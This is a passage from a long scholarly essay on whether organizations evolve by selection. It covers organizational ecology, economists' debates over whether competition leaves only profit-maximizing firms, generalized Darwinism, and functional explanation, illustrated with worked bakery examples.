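Ecologists also asked when organizations do better by specializing. A specialist restaurant uses all its staff and equipment on one kind of meal, while a generalist keeps some capacity that it does not always need. Freeman and Hannan argued in 1983 that the answer depends on how long a market's ups and downs last as well as how large they are. The usual advice had been that generalists do better in an unstable market because they spread their risks. But a specialist can survive a bad week, even a very bad one, so short swings favour specialists. Generalists gain the advantage only when the swings are both long and large.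 Freeman and Hannan's restaurant data supported this, but Singh and Lumsden thought there had been too little research to settle the question.

Carroll's 1985 theory of *resource partitioning* deals with markets in which large producers have lower costs. When a city has a dozen general newspapers, they compete for readers everywhere, including those a small specialist paper depends on, and they win because of their size. When only two remain, both aim at the middle of the market, which leaves room for a business daily or a paper in Polish. So as a market becomes more concentrated, death rates should rise among generalists and fall among specialists. The theory is attractive because it explains how a few giants and many tiny firms can flourish in one industry, as they do in American brewing. Singh and Lumsden found the evidence favourable but wanted tests in more industries. They also describe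 a study by Carroll and Huo of local newspapers in which customers and competitors mainly affected circulation, while political turmoil had more effect on which papers opened and closed, so performance and survival apparently depended on different things there.

### Does changing the core kill organizations?

The 1984 argument depends most on the claim that changing an organization's core raises its risk of failure, and the evidence is mixed. Kelly and Amburgey summarize two earlier studies. Among Toronto voluntary organizations, a new sponsor or service area raised the risk of failure, but new goals and a new structure did not. A change of chief executive, which counts as peripheral, lowered the risk. Heather Haveman's 1990 study of California savings and loan associations, which are mortgage lenders, found that three kinds of core change raised the risk and five made no difference.

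Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. They recorded four kinds of core change: expanding from one product, such as passengers, to several; narrowing from several to one; buying into other businesses; and leaving them. None had a detectable effect on failure, but the airlines made only 89 such changes in all, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Across the three studies, five of the sixteen kinds of change were harmful.

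Kelly and Amburgey also looked at deregulation, which in October 1978 ended federal control of airline fares and of entry into the industry. They had expected existing airlines to change strategy more often afterwards, but the airlines did so less often. This seems to support inertia theory, although Kelly and Amburgey count it against the theory. The rules changed suddenly, the incumbents mostly stayed as they were, and the number of new airlines jumped. The number of failures jumped too, but the failure rate did not, because there were more airlines.

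Amburgey and Kelly later studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years with William Barnett, and found that core change did raise the risk of failure. The added risk was highest right after the change and faded if the newspaper survived, as though the change had made it new again. The risk rose most for old newspapers. This may help explain why studies disagree. Kelly and Amburgey's airline study added up all the changes each airline had ever made, so it could easily have missed a danger that lasts a year or two.

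Hannan and James Baron followed nearly 200 Silicon Valley technology start-ups and classified how each hired, motivated and controlled its staff. George reports that firms that changed their employment model were more than twice as likely to fail as similar firms that kept theirs, and that over three years the stable firms grew almost three times as fast. The change did the most harm when the first chief executive made it and then stayed. But companies in trouble are more likely to overhaul their management, which may explain part of the difference.

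It is also unclear what belongs to the core. Kelly and Amburgey list a change of structure among the core changes in Toronto, while Singh and Lumsden, describing a related study of the same population, call structure peripheral. If researchers can reclassify a feature as core or peripheral, it is hard to tell when a result contradicts the theory. Carroll's review also counts radical transformation as a form of organizational death, along with dissolution and merger. Anyone who applies that definition strictly will never observe a radical adaptation, because the organization that adapted will appear in the data as one death and one birth.

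These studies suggest that some core changes are dangerous for a while, particularly in old organizations. Hannan and Freeman needed stronger evidence to show that organizational populations change mostly through replacement rather than adaptation.

### The objections

Charles Perrow argued that ecologists explained the fate of small, unimportant firms, while the large organizations that dominate society rarely die. Carroll replied that only 53.6 per cent of the companies on the 1955 Fortune 500, the magazine's list of the largest American industrial companies, were still on it in the same form in 1975. Leaving the list is not the same as dying, since many of these firms shrank or were taken over, and Singh and Lumsden concede that selection probably matters less for very large organizations. Carroll had stronger evidence on colleges. Perrow had said that society does not let schools go out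 of business, but of 516 colleges founded in sixteen American states up to 1927, 412 had closed.

The density curves have a related weakness: they count a brewery with ten workers and one with ten thousand as one brewery each. Barnett and Amburgey therefore weighted telephone companies by size. When they included both the plain and weighted counts in the same model, the predicted curves for the plain count disappeared. Singh and Lumsden considered this a serious rival explanation, but warned that such results change a lot with small changes to the model.

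Lynne Zucker objected that nobody had observed legitimation. Ecologists counted organizations, saw death rates fall as numbers rose, and inferred that the public had come to accept them. Carroll and Hannan answered that institutional sociologists also infer legitimacy indirectly, which is true but does not show that the inference is right. Singh and Lumsden point out that early semiconductor firms may have survived better because they copied one another's technical skills. Official endorsement, which researchers can observe directly, did lower death rates among the Toronto organizations.

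The most familiar objection to organizational ecology is that managers make choices. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, listed adaptation versus selection, and constraint versus managers' choice, among six debates running through the subject. Singh and Lumsden call the charge of determinism "simply wrong". Hannan and Freeman had said in 1977 that leaders devise strategies and that organizations adapt. In the ecologists' account, an organization's environment consists largely of other organizations, whose managers also make choices. The ecologists' models give probabilities of survival, so a badly adapted organization may still last for decades.

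This answers the charge that ecologists deny choice, but leaves open how much difference the choices make. In the Price equation, adaptation and selection are two parts of a single total, although Singh and Lumsden say that they belong to different levels of analysis and so hardly conflict. A study of death rates cannot measure how large each part is. Economists have measured the parts for productivity by adding up the contributions of entry, exit, growth and improvement within firms.

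### The programme since its peak

Organizational ecologists did most of their best-known counts of organizations in the 1980s and 1990s. By 2002 Hannan had come to think that organizational forms are "social constructions, rooted in identities", and much of the later theory concerns how audiences classify organizations. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, list identity as one of the four main lines of ecological research, along with density dependence, resource partitioning and inertia. *Organizational Ecology*, a Masaryk University course handout, reports that a 2006 review by Joel Baum and Andrew Shipilov found conclusive support for only a few of the theory's concepts, and that little research has followed. The handout suggests a shortage of data may be one reason. Testing these ideas takes a near-complete record of births and deaths, often over a century or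 more, and few trades have left one. For his study of small breweries, Carroll had to turn to collectors of beer mats.

As of 2026, the evidence on whether core change causes organizations to fail still comes largely from the older studies of newspapers, airlines and savings associations.

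## Does competition leave only firms that maximize profit?

Textbook economic theory assumes that a firm maximizes profit, picking whichever prices, outputs and methods will earn it the most. Few managers work this way, and most could not if they tried, because they do not know next year's demand or their rivals' plans. In the early 1950s some economists argued that this might not matter, since competition would close the firms that made less profitable choices.

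### Alchian's travellers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, doubted that "maximize profit" tells a manager what to do. If one project earns more on average than another but may also lose a great deal, a manager can prefer one range of possible outcomes to the other, but nobody can know beforehand which project will earn more.

Alchian argued that firms that realize positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led to either result. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody is loafing.

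Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only people still moving are on that road, and an observer might take them for good planners. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, so the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

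The same reasoning lets an economist make predictions about firms. Suppose wages rise and every manager truthfully says that this hasn't affected hiring. Firms that happen to use little labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm then uses less labour. In the Price equation, the whole change would be in the selection term.

Luck can also keep a firm alive for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so are still playing after a thousand. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence about its management unless you know how many firms started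 out with it.

Alchian thought that managers copy successful firms rather than act at random, and that they occasionally copy them wrongly in a way that turns out better. But he doubted that this would lead them to the best possible policy, because a firm that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

### Friedman's stronger claim

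Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, went much further. He argued that a firm may decide by habit or by chance, but it will prosper and expand if its decisions happen to match those of an informed profit maximizer, and otherwise it will tend to lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized profit, because the assumption "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". He compared the firm to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he had worked out the geometry of each shot.

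*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* calls the claim that only profit-maximizing firms survive the extreme form of the argument, since Alchian had claimed only that the relatively better firms survive. Suppose the three bakeries in a town earn 2, 3 and 4 per cent on their capital, and a perfectly run bakery would earn 10. All three make a profit, so they pass Alchian's test. Friedman's conclusion holds only if somebody opens a perfectly run bakery and takes their customers.

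Whether competition leaves only profit-maximizing firms matters because economists assume that firms maximize profit when they predict how firms will respond to a tax or a minimum wage. Alchian warned that such predictions depend on how close firms were to the best policy before the change. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, describes the argument that competition selects for profit maximizers as an informal "crutch" for standard theory. The argument still has defenders. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, hold that markets "adopt" the firms that fit them best, so economists can model those firms as if they maximized profit.

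### What would have to be true

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions selection would produce a population of profit-maximizing firms. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, notes that this critique is much less well known than the essay it answers.

Selection can make good behaviour more common only if the firms that behave well go on doing so. If a bakery sets a good price this year by luck and picks another at random next year, its survival does not make good prices more common. Alchian's travellers meet this condition because each keeps to one road. Winter and Richard Nelson later built their evolutionary economics around lasting habits, which they called routines.

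For competition to leave only firms that maximize profit, profitable firms must also expand. Weber's putter-out made a decent living and did not want a bigger business. If all profitable firms were like that, the less profitable ones would keep their customers. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) starts from the failure of this condition.

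Finally, conditions must stay the same long enough for the better firms to win. A bakery with a big automatic oven may beat its rivals while fuel is cheap and lose to them when it is expensive. Selection can itself change which firms do best, because the winners' growth changes prices. Even if prices settle, selection tests only what firms did in the conditions that occurred. A bakery that has charged £2 a loaf for years may have survived because £2 happened to be the best price. Its survival does not show how it will respond when costs change, which is what Friedman's assumption is supposed to predict.

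Market power is another reason competition may not leave only firms that maximize profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, points out that a firm large enough to affect its rivals can gain from spite. If a price cut costs it £10,000 and costs a profit-maximizing rival £15,000, both firms become less likely to survive, but the rival's chances fall more.

### A bakery that pays out too much

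Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, firms that maximize profit are certain to fail eventually, while others have a chance of lasting forever. They measure profit by what owners and investors receive. A profit-maximizing owner chooses payouts to maximize their expected total, counting later payouts for less than earlier ones. A firm fails when its capital reaches zero.

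Take a bakery that opens with £50,000 and earns £10,000 a year on average. Earnings swing widely, with a standard deviation of £20,000, so about one year in three brings a loss. If the owner always takes out a fixed sum each year, the chance that the bakery never fails is

$$P = 1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

- $y$ is the starting capital, here 50 (all sums are in thousands of pounds).
- $m$ is average yearly earnings, here 10.
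- $w$ is the yearly payout. If it is as large as $m$ or larger, the chance of lasting for ever is zero.
- $s$ is the variance of a year's earnings, the square of the standard deviation, here 400.

If the owner takes £7,000 a year, the bakery's chance of surviving is 1 − e^(−0.75), or 53 per cent. The bakery keeps £3,000 a year on average, so if it gets through the early years, its reserve usually grows large enough to cover later losses.

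The maximizing owner instead lets the reserve grow to a certain level and takes out everything above it. When the till is nearly empty, an extra pound left in the business is worth more than a pound in the owner's pocket, because it may prevent closure. This protection is worth less as the reserve grows, and at some level it is no longer worth waiting for the money. If a pound next year is worth about 10 per cent less than a pound now, that level is about £57,000. The reserve can therefore never exceed £57,000, and a run of losses that large will come sooner or later.

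If a hundred bakeries of each kind open together, the expected numbers still open are:

| Years after opening | Maximizers | Owners who take £7,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 72 |
| 30 | 33 | 60 |
| 100 | 2 | 54 |
| For ever | 0 | 53 |

Competition for investors does not change the result, because both kinds of bakery can raise money. At 10 per cent a year, the maximizer's expected payouts are worth about £93,000 today and the steady payer's about £55,000. Both are more than the £50,000 needed to open, so investors who want 10 per cent can get it from either bakery. Dutta and Radner show more generally that non-maximizers can raise money whenever some firms could offer more than the going return. New firms do not change the result either. If one bakery of each kind opened every year, the number of maximizers would level off at about 27, because they last about 27 years on average,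 while the number of steady payers would keep growing.

How far this applies to real firms depends on a few assumptions. Maximizers may take a very long time to fail. If the owner discounts the future at 5 per cent instead of 10, the reserve rises to about £84,000 and the average maximizer lasts more than a century, by which time bread-making will have changed. The firms in the model also do not compete for customers. A steady payer that survives piles up cash, which could attract a takeover. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of the model and say that including them might or might not change the results much, depending on what a takeover costs. If takeovers are very expensive, nobody will attempt one, and at a moderate cost the threat may limit the hoarding without ending it.

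Refinancing seems the most serious difficulty. When the maximizer runs out of cash, another £50,000 would buy payouts worth about £93,000, so investors should provide it unless fees and worse terms would cost them more than about £43,000. Dutta and Radner reply that these costs might rise with each rescue until somebody gives up, and that investors who cannot observe a manager's conduct may have good reason to stop after enough losses. That is plausible for a small bakery but less so for a large company with audited accounts.

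Friedman's argument holds in their model in one case, when anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no investor would then accept less than the best return. With any delay in copying, however short, some firms that don't maximize profit get funded.

### Patient owners and mistaken investors

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, reached a conclusion closer to Friedman's. In their first model, each capitalist owns one firm and cannot borrow, so a firm grows only through what its owner reinvests, and no firm suffers bad luck. Among equally patient owners, one who consistently earns a higher return drives the others out.

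Long-run survival also depends on the owner's patience. It is determined by the return multiplied by the owner's discount factor, which is the value the owner puts on a pound next year compared with a pound today. A maximizer who earns 10 per cent and has a discount factor of 0.93 has a product of 1.10 × 0.93, or 1.02. A less able owner who earns 6 per cent and has a factor of 0.98 has a product of 1.04. If those figures persisted, the maximizer would lose ground to the other owner by spending money that the other reinvests.

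Even when only maximizers are left, the market need not settle into the state that textbooks describe. As some firms grow, their output pushes prices down, and other firms become more profitable than the growing ones. Blume and Easley give examples in which prices cycle forever and consumers do worse than they could. They agree with the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who said that anyone who believes that firms maximize profit because of selection should build the theory on selection itself.

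They then let firms raise money from outside investors. If every investor judges firms correctly, nobody funds a non-maximizer, so there are none for selection to remove. If investors disagree, the outcome depends on whether the mistaken ones lose their money. Suppose two people with equal wealth bet against each other on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On each toss, one splits all her money 60:40 between heads and tails, the other splits all his 50:50, and the pool is divided in proportion to the winning stakes. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, she has about seven and a half times as much as he has.

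In 2006, Blume and Easley proved that if people can trade claims on every possible event, investors with accurate beliefs win out over equally patient investors with wrong beliefs. The result can fail if some risks have no market, as is usual in real life. In their 2002 examples, mistaken investors sometimes grew richer and kept non-maximizing firms going by repeatedly investing in them. Persistent luck can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's luck carries over from year to year and is occasionally extreme, so selection can work against the most skilled firms.

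### Orderly markets without maximizers

Some patterns that economists attribute to maximizing can arise without maximizers or selection. In 1962 Gary Becker considered households that spend their income at random. Suppose each has £100 and bread costs £2 a loaf. A household can afford up to 50 loaves, and if all choices within its budget are equally likely, the average purchase is 25. If the price rises to £4, the average falls to 12.5. Demand falls because households can afford less bread, even though they still choose at random. Becker applied similar reasoning to firms, which cannot run at a loss indefinitely.

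Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested the idea in 1993 with "zero-intelligence" trading programs, which named prices at random between 1 and 200. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers call out prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Each market had six buyers and six sellers. Every buyer had a value for each unit, and every seller had a cost. Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different values and costs, and graduate business students traded in the same markets for comparison.

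Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the largest possible total gain that the traders achieved. The students averaged about 98 per cent. Programs that could bid anything averaged 78 per cent, and only 49 per cent in one market. When they barred the programs from bidding above their value or offering below their cost, the average rose to about 99 per cent. Under this rule, no trader can lose money on a trade, and a buyer who values a unit highly can bid over a wider range, so a random bid from that buyer is more likely to meet an offer.

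Later work narrowed the finding. In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the programs' average prices come close to the competitive price only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, so high efficiency does not guarantee the competitive price. In 2007 Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat argued that refusing to trade at a loss is part of a trader's individual rationality, not a rule of the market. That seems the right way to classify it, but the result is the same whether the restriction is imposed on traders or is their own habit, and refusing losses is far less demanding than maximizing profit.

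Firms that cannot lose money indefinitely face a similar limit. In these models, a firm survives as long as it doesn't run out of money. Trying to make a profit helps, but so do patience, luck and a loyal backer, and paying the owners as much as possible can make survival less likely. The survival formula also doesn't depend on where the £7,000 goes. A bakery that gave that much to the poor every year would have the same 53 per cent chance of lasting for ever, if it earned as much and somebody put up the first £50,000 without wanting it back.

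## Do organizations evolve, or do they merely survive or fail?

A bakery that gives away £7,000 a year may last for ever, but its generosity will spread only if the bakery grows or somebody copies it. Selection cannot build anything complicated without copying, so whether organizations evolve or merely survive and fail depends on inheritance, or how closely new organizations resemble the successful ones before them.

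### Routines in the place of genes

In 1982 Nelson and Winter proposed that firms inherit routines, such as the order in which a bakery fires its ovens or the rule by which it sets prices. Routines outlast the people who carry them out, and other firms can copy them.

Some scholars think the evolution of organizations is more than an analogy with biology. Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues (2008), in *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism*, argue that Darwin's principles of variation, inheritance and selection apply to any population whose members differ, compete for scarce resources and can pass on solutions to problems of survival. They think these principles cover both species and firms, just as the laws of motion cover both planets and billiard balls, which have little else in common. They do not claim that firms have anything like DNA, or that genes explain how people do business.

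They distinguish *replicators*, which leave copies, from *interactors*, whose success or failure decides which copies spread. Genes and organisms are the usual biological examples. Three of the six authors (Aldrich, Hodgson and Knudsen) treat habits and routines as replicators and firms as interactors. Others prefer ideas as replicators and individuals or groups as interactors. This disagreement is awkward for a theory meant to guide research, but the distinction is useful because it allows for a routine that outlives the bakery where it began. It also excludes some kinds of spread, such as laughter passing through a room. Everybody there already knows how to laugh, whereas replication gives the recipient a new capacity that it can pass on.

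The economist Ulrich Witt has long opposed this programme. His *Generic Features of Evolution and Its Continuity* calls it problematic to borrow neo-Darwinian concepts for subjects outside biology. In his view, natural selection produced human beings and still limits what they can do, but within those limits people change their economies by learning and inventing, which follow their own rules. Christian Cordes also starts from the behaviour that evolution has built into people, and thinks the three abstract principles add little.

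Witt also holds that economies change mainly because new ideas spread, not because selection weeds out bad ones. Aldrich and colleagues reply that this is a claim about the relative size of the two terms in the Price equation, which researchers can settle only by measuring them. They add that without selection nothing would remove useless novelties. Treating the dispute as a question of measurement answers Witt's objection, but it also makes generalized Darwinism compatible with almost any result, including one in which selection hardly matters.

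Guido Buenstorf, who studies the history of industries, objected that treating routines like genes leaves out the details that matter economically. He preferred theories of how descent, experience and learning make firms better or worse competitors. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be “Generalized” and of what use would this be?*, turned to the history of biology. In the early twentieth century Darwin's theory had several rivals. Some biologists thought that organisms inherit what their parents acquired during life, some that variation runs in fixed directions, and some that new kinds appear in sudden jumps. All these theories allowed for variation, inheritance and selection but differed over how each works. Biologists settled the matter by studying the details and drew up general principles afterwards. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt found little evidence that starting from the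 principles had improved any explanation in economics.

Hodgson and Knudsen granted in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism* (2006) that Darwinian principles are never sufficient on their own, but insisted that they are always necessary. Aldrich and colleagues described their programme as in its infancy. Reydon (2025) has argued that people who take evolutionary theory into other fields are using a general style of thinking rather than straightforwardly applying the theory. Such a style of thinking seems to be what generalized Darwinism has so far contributed to the study of organizations.

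In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith avoided the yes-or-no question by treating populations as more or less Darwinian. Any Darwinian population needs some variation, some differences in reproduction that result from it, and some inheritance. To produce complex adaptations, it also needs members that inherit traits faithfully and whose success depends more on their own features than on luck or location. Small changes in a feature should usually make small differences to success, so that the population can improve step by step. Bacteria meet all these conditions well. Firms vary a great deal, and most changes to a shift pattern have small effects, but their success depends heavily on luck and location. The main dispute is over how faithfully firms inherit traits.

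### The sceptics' arithmetic

Two essayists put that score very low. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics by asking how much pressure there is. For selection to build complex adaptations, he argued, the members of a population must replicate and differ substantially in both their characteristics and how many copies they leave, and these two differences must stay correlated. Descendants must inherit the characteristics with high fidelity over many generations, new members must often replace a large part of the population, and all of this must continue through many rounds.

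Firms compete, die and occasionally spin off new firms. But much of a firm's character comes from a few leading people, whom a new firm cannot copy. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren do not much resemble it, any selection more than four generations ago has left no trace. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread. A gene a thousand letters long has a better than 99 per cent chance of staying unchanged for that long. A business practice that each new firm copies correctly nine times out of ten has about a one in three chance of lasting ten generations.

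Yudkowsky compared corporations to stars. Stars that explode soon after they form are less likely to be visible tonight, so the stars we see are a selected group. But new stars do not copy old ones, and astronomers don't expect to find intricate structures in them that seem designed to make them burn longer.

Keeping the best half of a population supplies one bit of selection, and keeping the best quarter supplies two. In general, keeping the best fraction $p$ supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Each bit can settle at most one yes-or-no question about how a firm should be built.

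The American car industry went through one of the harshest shakeouts on record. Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, counted 714 firms that entered it between 1895 and 1925, and only nine producers were left in 1941. If those nine were the best, that is 6.3 bits of selection. Most selection is much weaker. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed law firms in Silicon Valley over fifty years and found that about 8 per cent failed in an average year. If the worst 8 per cent fail each year, that is 0.12 bits a year, or about 1.2 over a decade.

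A complicated structure takes many more bits to specify. The bakery that has to get twenty yes-or-no choices right needs 20 bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 2,000-letter page of a staff manual takes about 2,000 bits. Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence produces the complex features of corporations, and that whether they went bankrupt accounts for only "a handful of additional bits". The manual example somewhat overstates the gap, because many different manuals would work equally well and selection has to find only one of them. Still, an enormous number of manuals would have to work to close a gap between 6 bits and 2,000.

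In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that whether a firm goes bankrupt gives only one bit of feedback on the millions or billions of decisions it made. Nobody can tell from that bit alone whether a firm failed because of the wrong accountant, the wrong city or a new regulation. Comparing many firms helps, since good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors, but later firms benefit only if they inherit those decisions reliably.

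Gwern thinks organizations do not evolve, because firms vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate. A division that a company spins off may have none of what made the parent successful. Gwern argues that if firms could clone themselves, every business today might descend from one superbly run company of fifty years ago. The absence of such a takeover is good evidence against exact copying, but not against copying of any kind, since even a perfectly copied bakery would not take over shipbuilding. Gwern still sees bankruptcy as a slow but unbiased check on planners inside firms, whose faster methods may aim at the wrong thing.

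Low-fidelity copying also uses up the available selection. Suppose a bakery has all twenty things right, and each new bakery copies each of them correctly nine times out of ten. Only 12 per cent of the copies (0.9^20) will have all twenty right. Unless the bakers correct their own mistakes, selection has to remove the other 88 per cent just to preserve the full recipe, which takes about three bits of selection per generation. If new bakeries copied each thing correctly 99 times out of 100, 82 per cent of the copies would be perfect. Preserving the recipe would then take only 0.3 bits, and the rest of the selection could go towards improving it. This is one reason a later section discusses what happens when an organization's staff can be copied.

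### Firms with parents

Damon Phillips's study of Silicon Valley law firms tests whether firms inherit anything. The area had six law partnerships in 1946 and 209 in 1996. Phillips used an annual directory of lawyers to trace where the founders of 513 firms had worked before. He counted a firm as offspring if at least one founder had worked at another Silicon Valley firm in the previous three years, and 137 firms (27 per cent) qualified. Offspring were less likely to fail than firms whose founders had no such local experience. The parent firms became more likely to fail after the founders left.

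The damage to the parents shows that some of what passes between law firms is moved rather than copied. Unlike a dividing cell, which keeps its genes, a firm loses the clients and junior colleagues that a departing partner takes to another firm.

Other results suggest that founders also bring ways of working. Phillips found that firms with several parents did worse than firms with one, whereas they should have done better if founders brought only clients and contacts. This fits his argument that founders from different firms would have to reconcile different ways of running a firm, although only 19 firms had more than one parent. Offspring whose founder had been a senior partner in a large firm also did worse. Phillips had expected this, reasoning that senior people would bring habits that suit a large, bureaucratic firm and hamper a small one. The offspring of failing firms did worse too,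 but this is weaker evidence because a failing firm has few clients to take. Phillips inferred all this from which firms survived, without observing the routines.

Steven Klepper's evidence on cars and semiconductors is more impressive. None of the first 69 American car makers was in the Detroit area. Olds Motor Works opened there in 1901, and by 1910 seven of the ten largest producers were there. Klepper traced the entrants' origins and found that *spin-offs*, firms whose founders had worked for another car maker, made up 48 per cent of entrants around Detroit and 15 per cent elsewhere. The five firms with the most spin-offs had all produced leading makes of car, and three of the spin-offs from Olds became industry leaders.

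Fairchild Semiconductor, which opened in 1957, played a similar part in Silicon Valley. By 1975 five of the ten largest American semiconductor producers were there: Fairchild, three of its spin-offs and one second-generation spin-off. Klepper concluded that in both industries the better firms had more offspring and their offspring performed better. If he is right, success among firms is at least partly heritable, which Gwern denies.

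Spin-offs probably did not inherit anything very specific. In Klepper's theory, firms have either high or low competence, and a spin-off can have high competence only if its parent does. A talented engineer could bring that competence to a new firm without copying any of the old firm's routines. Klepper (2007) also argued, in *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit*, that employees founded spin-offs because they disagreed with their employers. People who leave over a disagreement deliberately set out to do at least one thing differently, on a point they think important. There is some doubt about Klepper's account of Detroit. *Scaling Production*, a paper for the Business History Conference, re-examines it because of two anomalies and notes that Klepper relied mainly on data about firms' survival.

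These lineages are also very short. Two generations appeared in the eighteen years after Fairchild opened, or about one every nine years. At that rate, Yudkowsky's 768 generations would take nearly 7,000 years.

### Franchises and imitators

Franchise chains copy an organization much more exactly than departing employees do. McDonald's, for example, sells people the right to run a restaurant on its pattern and uses manuals, training and inspections to keep them to it. But the restaurants are so alike that selection among them can produce little change. Yudkowsky made this point about imaginary machines that build copies of themselves. If engineers encrypted the building instructions so that any change would scramble them, the machines could copy themselves accurately for thousands of generations and hardly evolve.

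Restaurants in a chain copy head office instead of one another, so an improvement in one of them spreads only if head office adopts it. A franchisee in Pennsylvania devised the Big Mac, and McDonald's put it on its national menu in 1968. Other restaurants then copied it very faithfully, but managers had selected it deliberately because they thought it would sell. Selection that nobody intends is more likely between chains, or between chains and independent restaurants.

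Firms can also copy others to which they have no connection. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggested that corporations were likely to copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, though W. Edwards Deming and others had urged it on them from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. The first reader then softened "is likely to be" to "conceivably could be". These comments are weak evidence, but the large and lasting differences in efficiency between firms, described in a later section, also suggest that imitation is slow and incomplete.

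Whether imitation counts as selection depends on what the population consists of. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 bakeries let their dough rise overnight, and ten others copy them during the year, while no bakery opens, closes or grows. If the population consists of bakeries, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, and the adaptation term accounts for the whole rise from 20 to 30 per cent. If it consists of routines, the 20 overnight routines have an average of 1.5 descendants each, and the other 80 have an average of 0.875. The selection term is then +0.10, and the adaptation term is zero. Witt and the generalized Darwinists may therefore disagree partly because they define the population differently.

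A count of routines can still reflect people's aims. If the ten bakers tasted the overnight bread and preferred it, they selected it by their own judgement. But if they copied everything the most profitable bakery did, without knowing which of its habits mattered, they may also have picked up habits that nobody wanted for their own sake.

### What a few bits can do

Yudkowsky's argument concerns the limits of what selection can design, but selection can have large effects without designing anything. Another reader of his essay imagined self-copying machines with a part that tells them when to stop. If that part failed in one machine and all its descendants, they would keep multiplying, and a single step of selection would have dramatic results.

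Whether a bakery gives bread away is an equally simple trait. One bit of selection can at most double a trait's share of a population, because keeping the best half doubles the share of any trait found only in that half. The bakeries that gave nothing away went from 50 to 86 per cent of the town's sales in ten years, which takes less than one bit. A trait that only one firm in a hundred has would need less than seven bits to take over completely. People had already designed both kinds of bakery, so selection only had to change their shares of sales.

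## When does survival explain why an organization has a feature?

After ten years, bakeries that give nothing away sell 86 per cent of the town's bread. One possible explanation for why their policy is so common is that it helps bakeries grow. This is a *functional explanation*, which accounts for a feature of an organization by what the feature does for it. It is correct here only because the policy became common when the bakeries that had it grew. If the council had banned free bread instead, the policy might help bakeries just as much, but growth would not be the reason most of them had it.

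Growth in earlier years explains why the policy is common now, so the explanation does not run backwards even though growth follows the policy. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, say that such an explanation therefore needs a history, either of selection or of reinforcement, in which people keep doing what has brought them rewards. Without that history, a researcher has shown only what the feature does today. For example, a table knife can tighten a loose screw, but households don't own table knives for that reason.

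Social scientists have often left out the history. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous examples, Karl Marx's view that the state served the interests of the ruling class and Émile Durkheim's view that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa defend Durkheim, arguing that he distinguished what the division of labour does from why it arose.

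### Elster's conditions

In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster, a critic of functional explanation, listed what a valid one would need. A feature exists because of its effect on some group only if all of these hold:

1. The feature has the effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who produce the feature do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognize the effect, or at least does not see that the feature causes it.
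5. The effect keeps the feature going, through a chain of causes that passes through the group.

Elster thought that most functional explanations fail on the fifth condition, because people who offer them show that something is useful and assume the rest. But he did not object to explaining firms' behaviour by competition that works like natural selection, according to *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of graduate seminar notes from the University of Wisconsin. Organizations in a market are therefore a favourable case for functional explanation, though someone still has to show that competition produced the feature, since firms can survive for years without being especially good.

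Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call Elster's third and fourth conditions an enormous mistake. A regular practice very rarely has a benefit that nobody intends and nobody notices, and claims about hidden benefits are hard to refute. The fourth condition also rules out ordinary learning, since somebody who repeats what worked has noticed that it worked.

They seem right that a functional explanation can do without these two conditions. But the stronger claim, that selection works regardless of members' aims, needs something in their place. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who taught the Wisconsin seminar, commented to students that the features a market selects need not be ones anybody chose to make the firm profitable. Some managers may still have chosen them for that reason.

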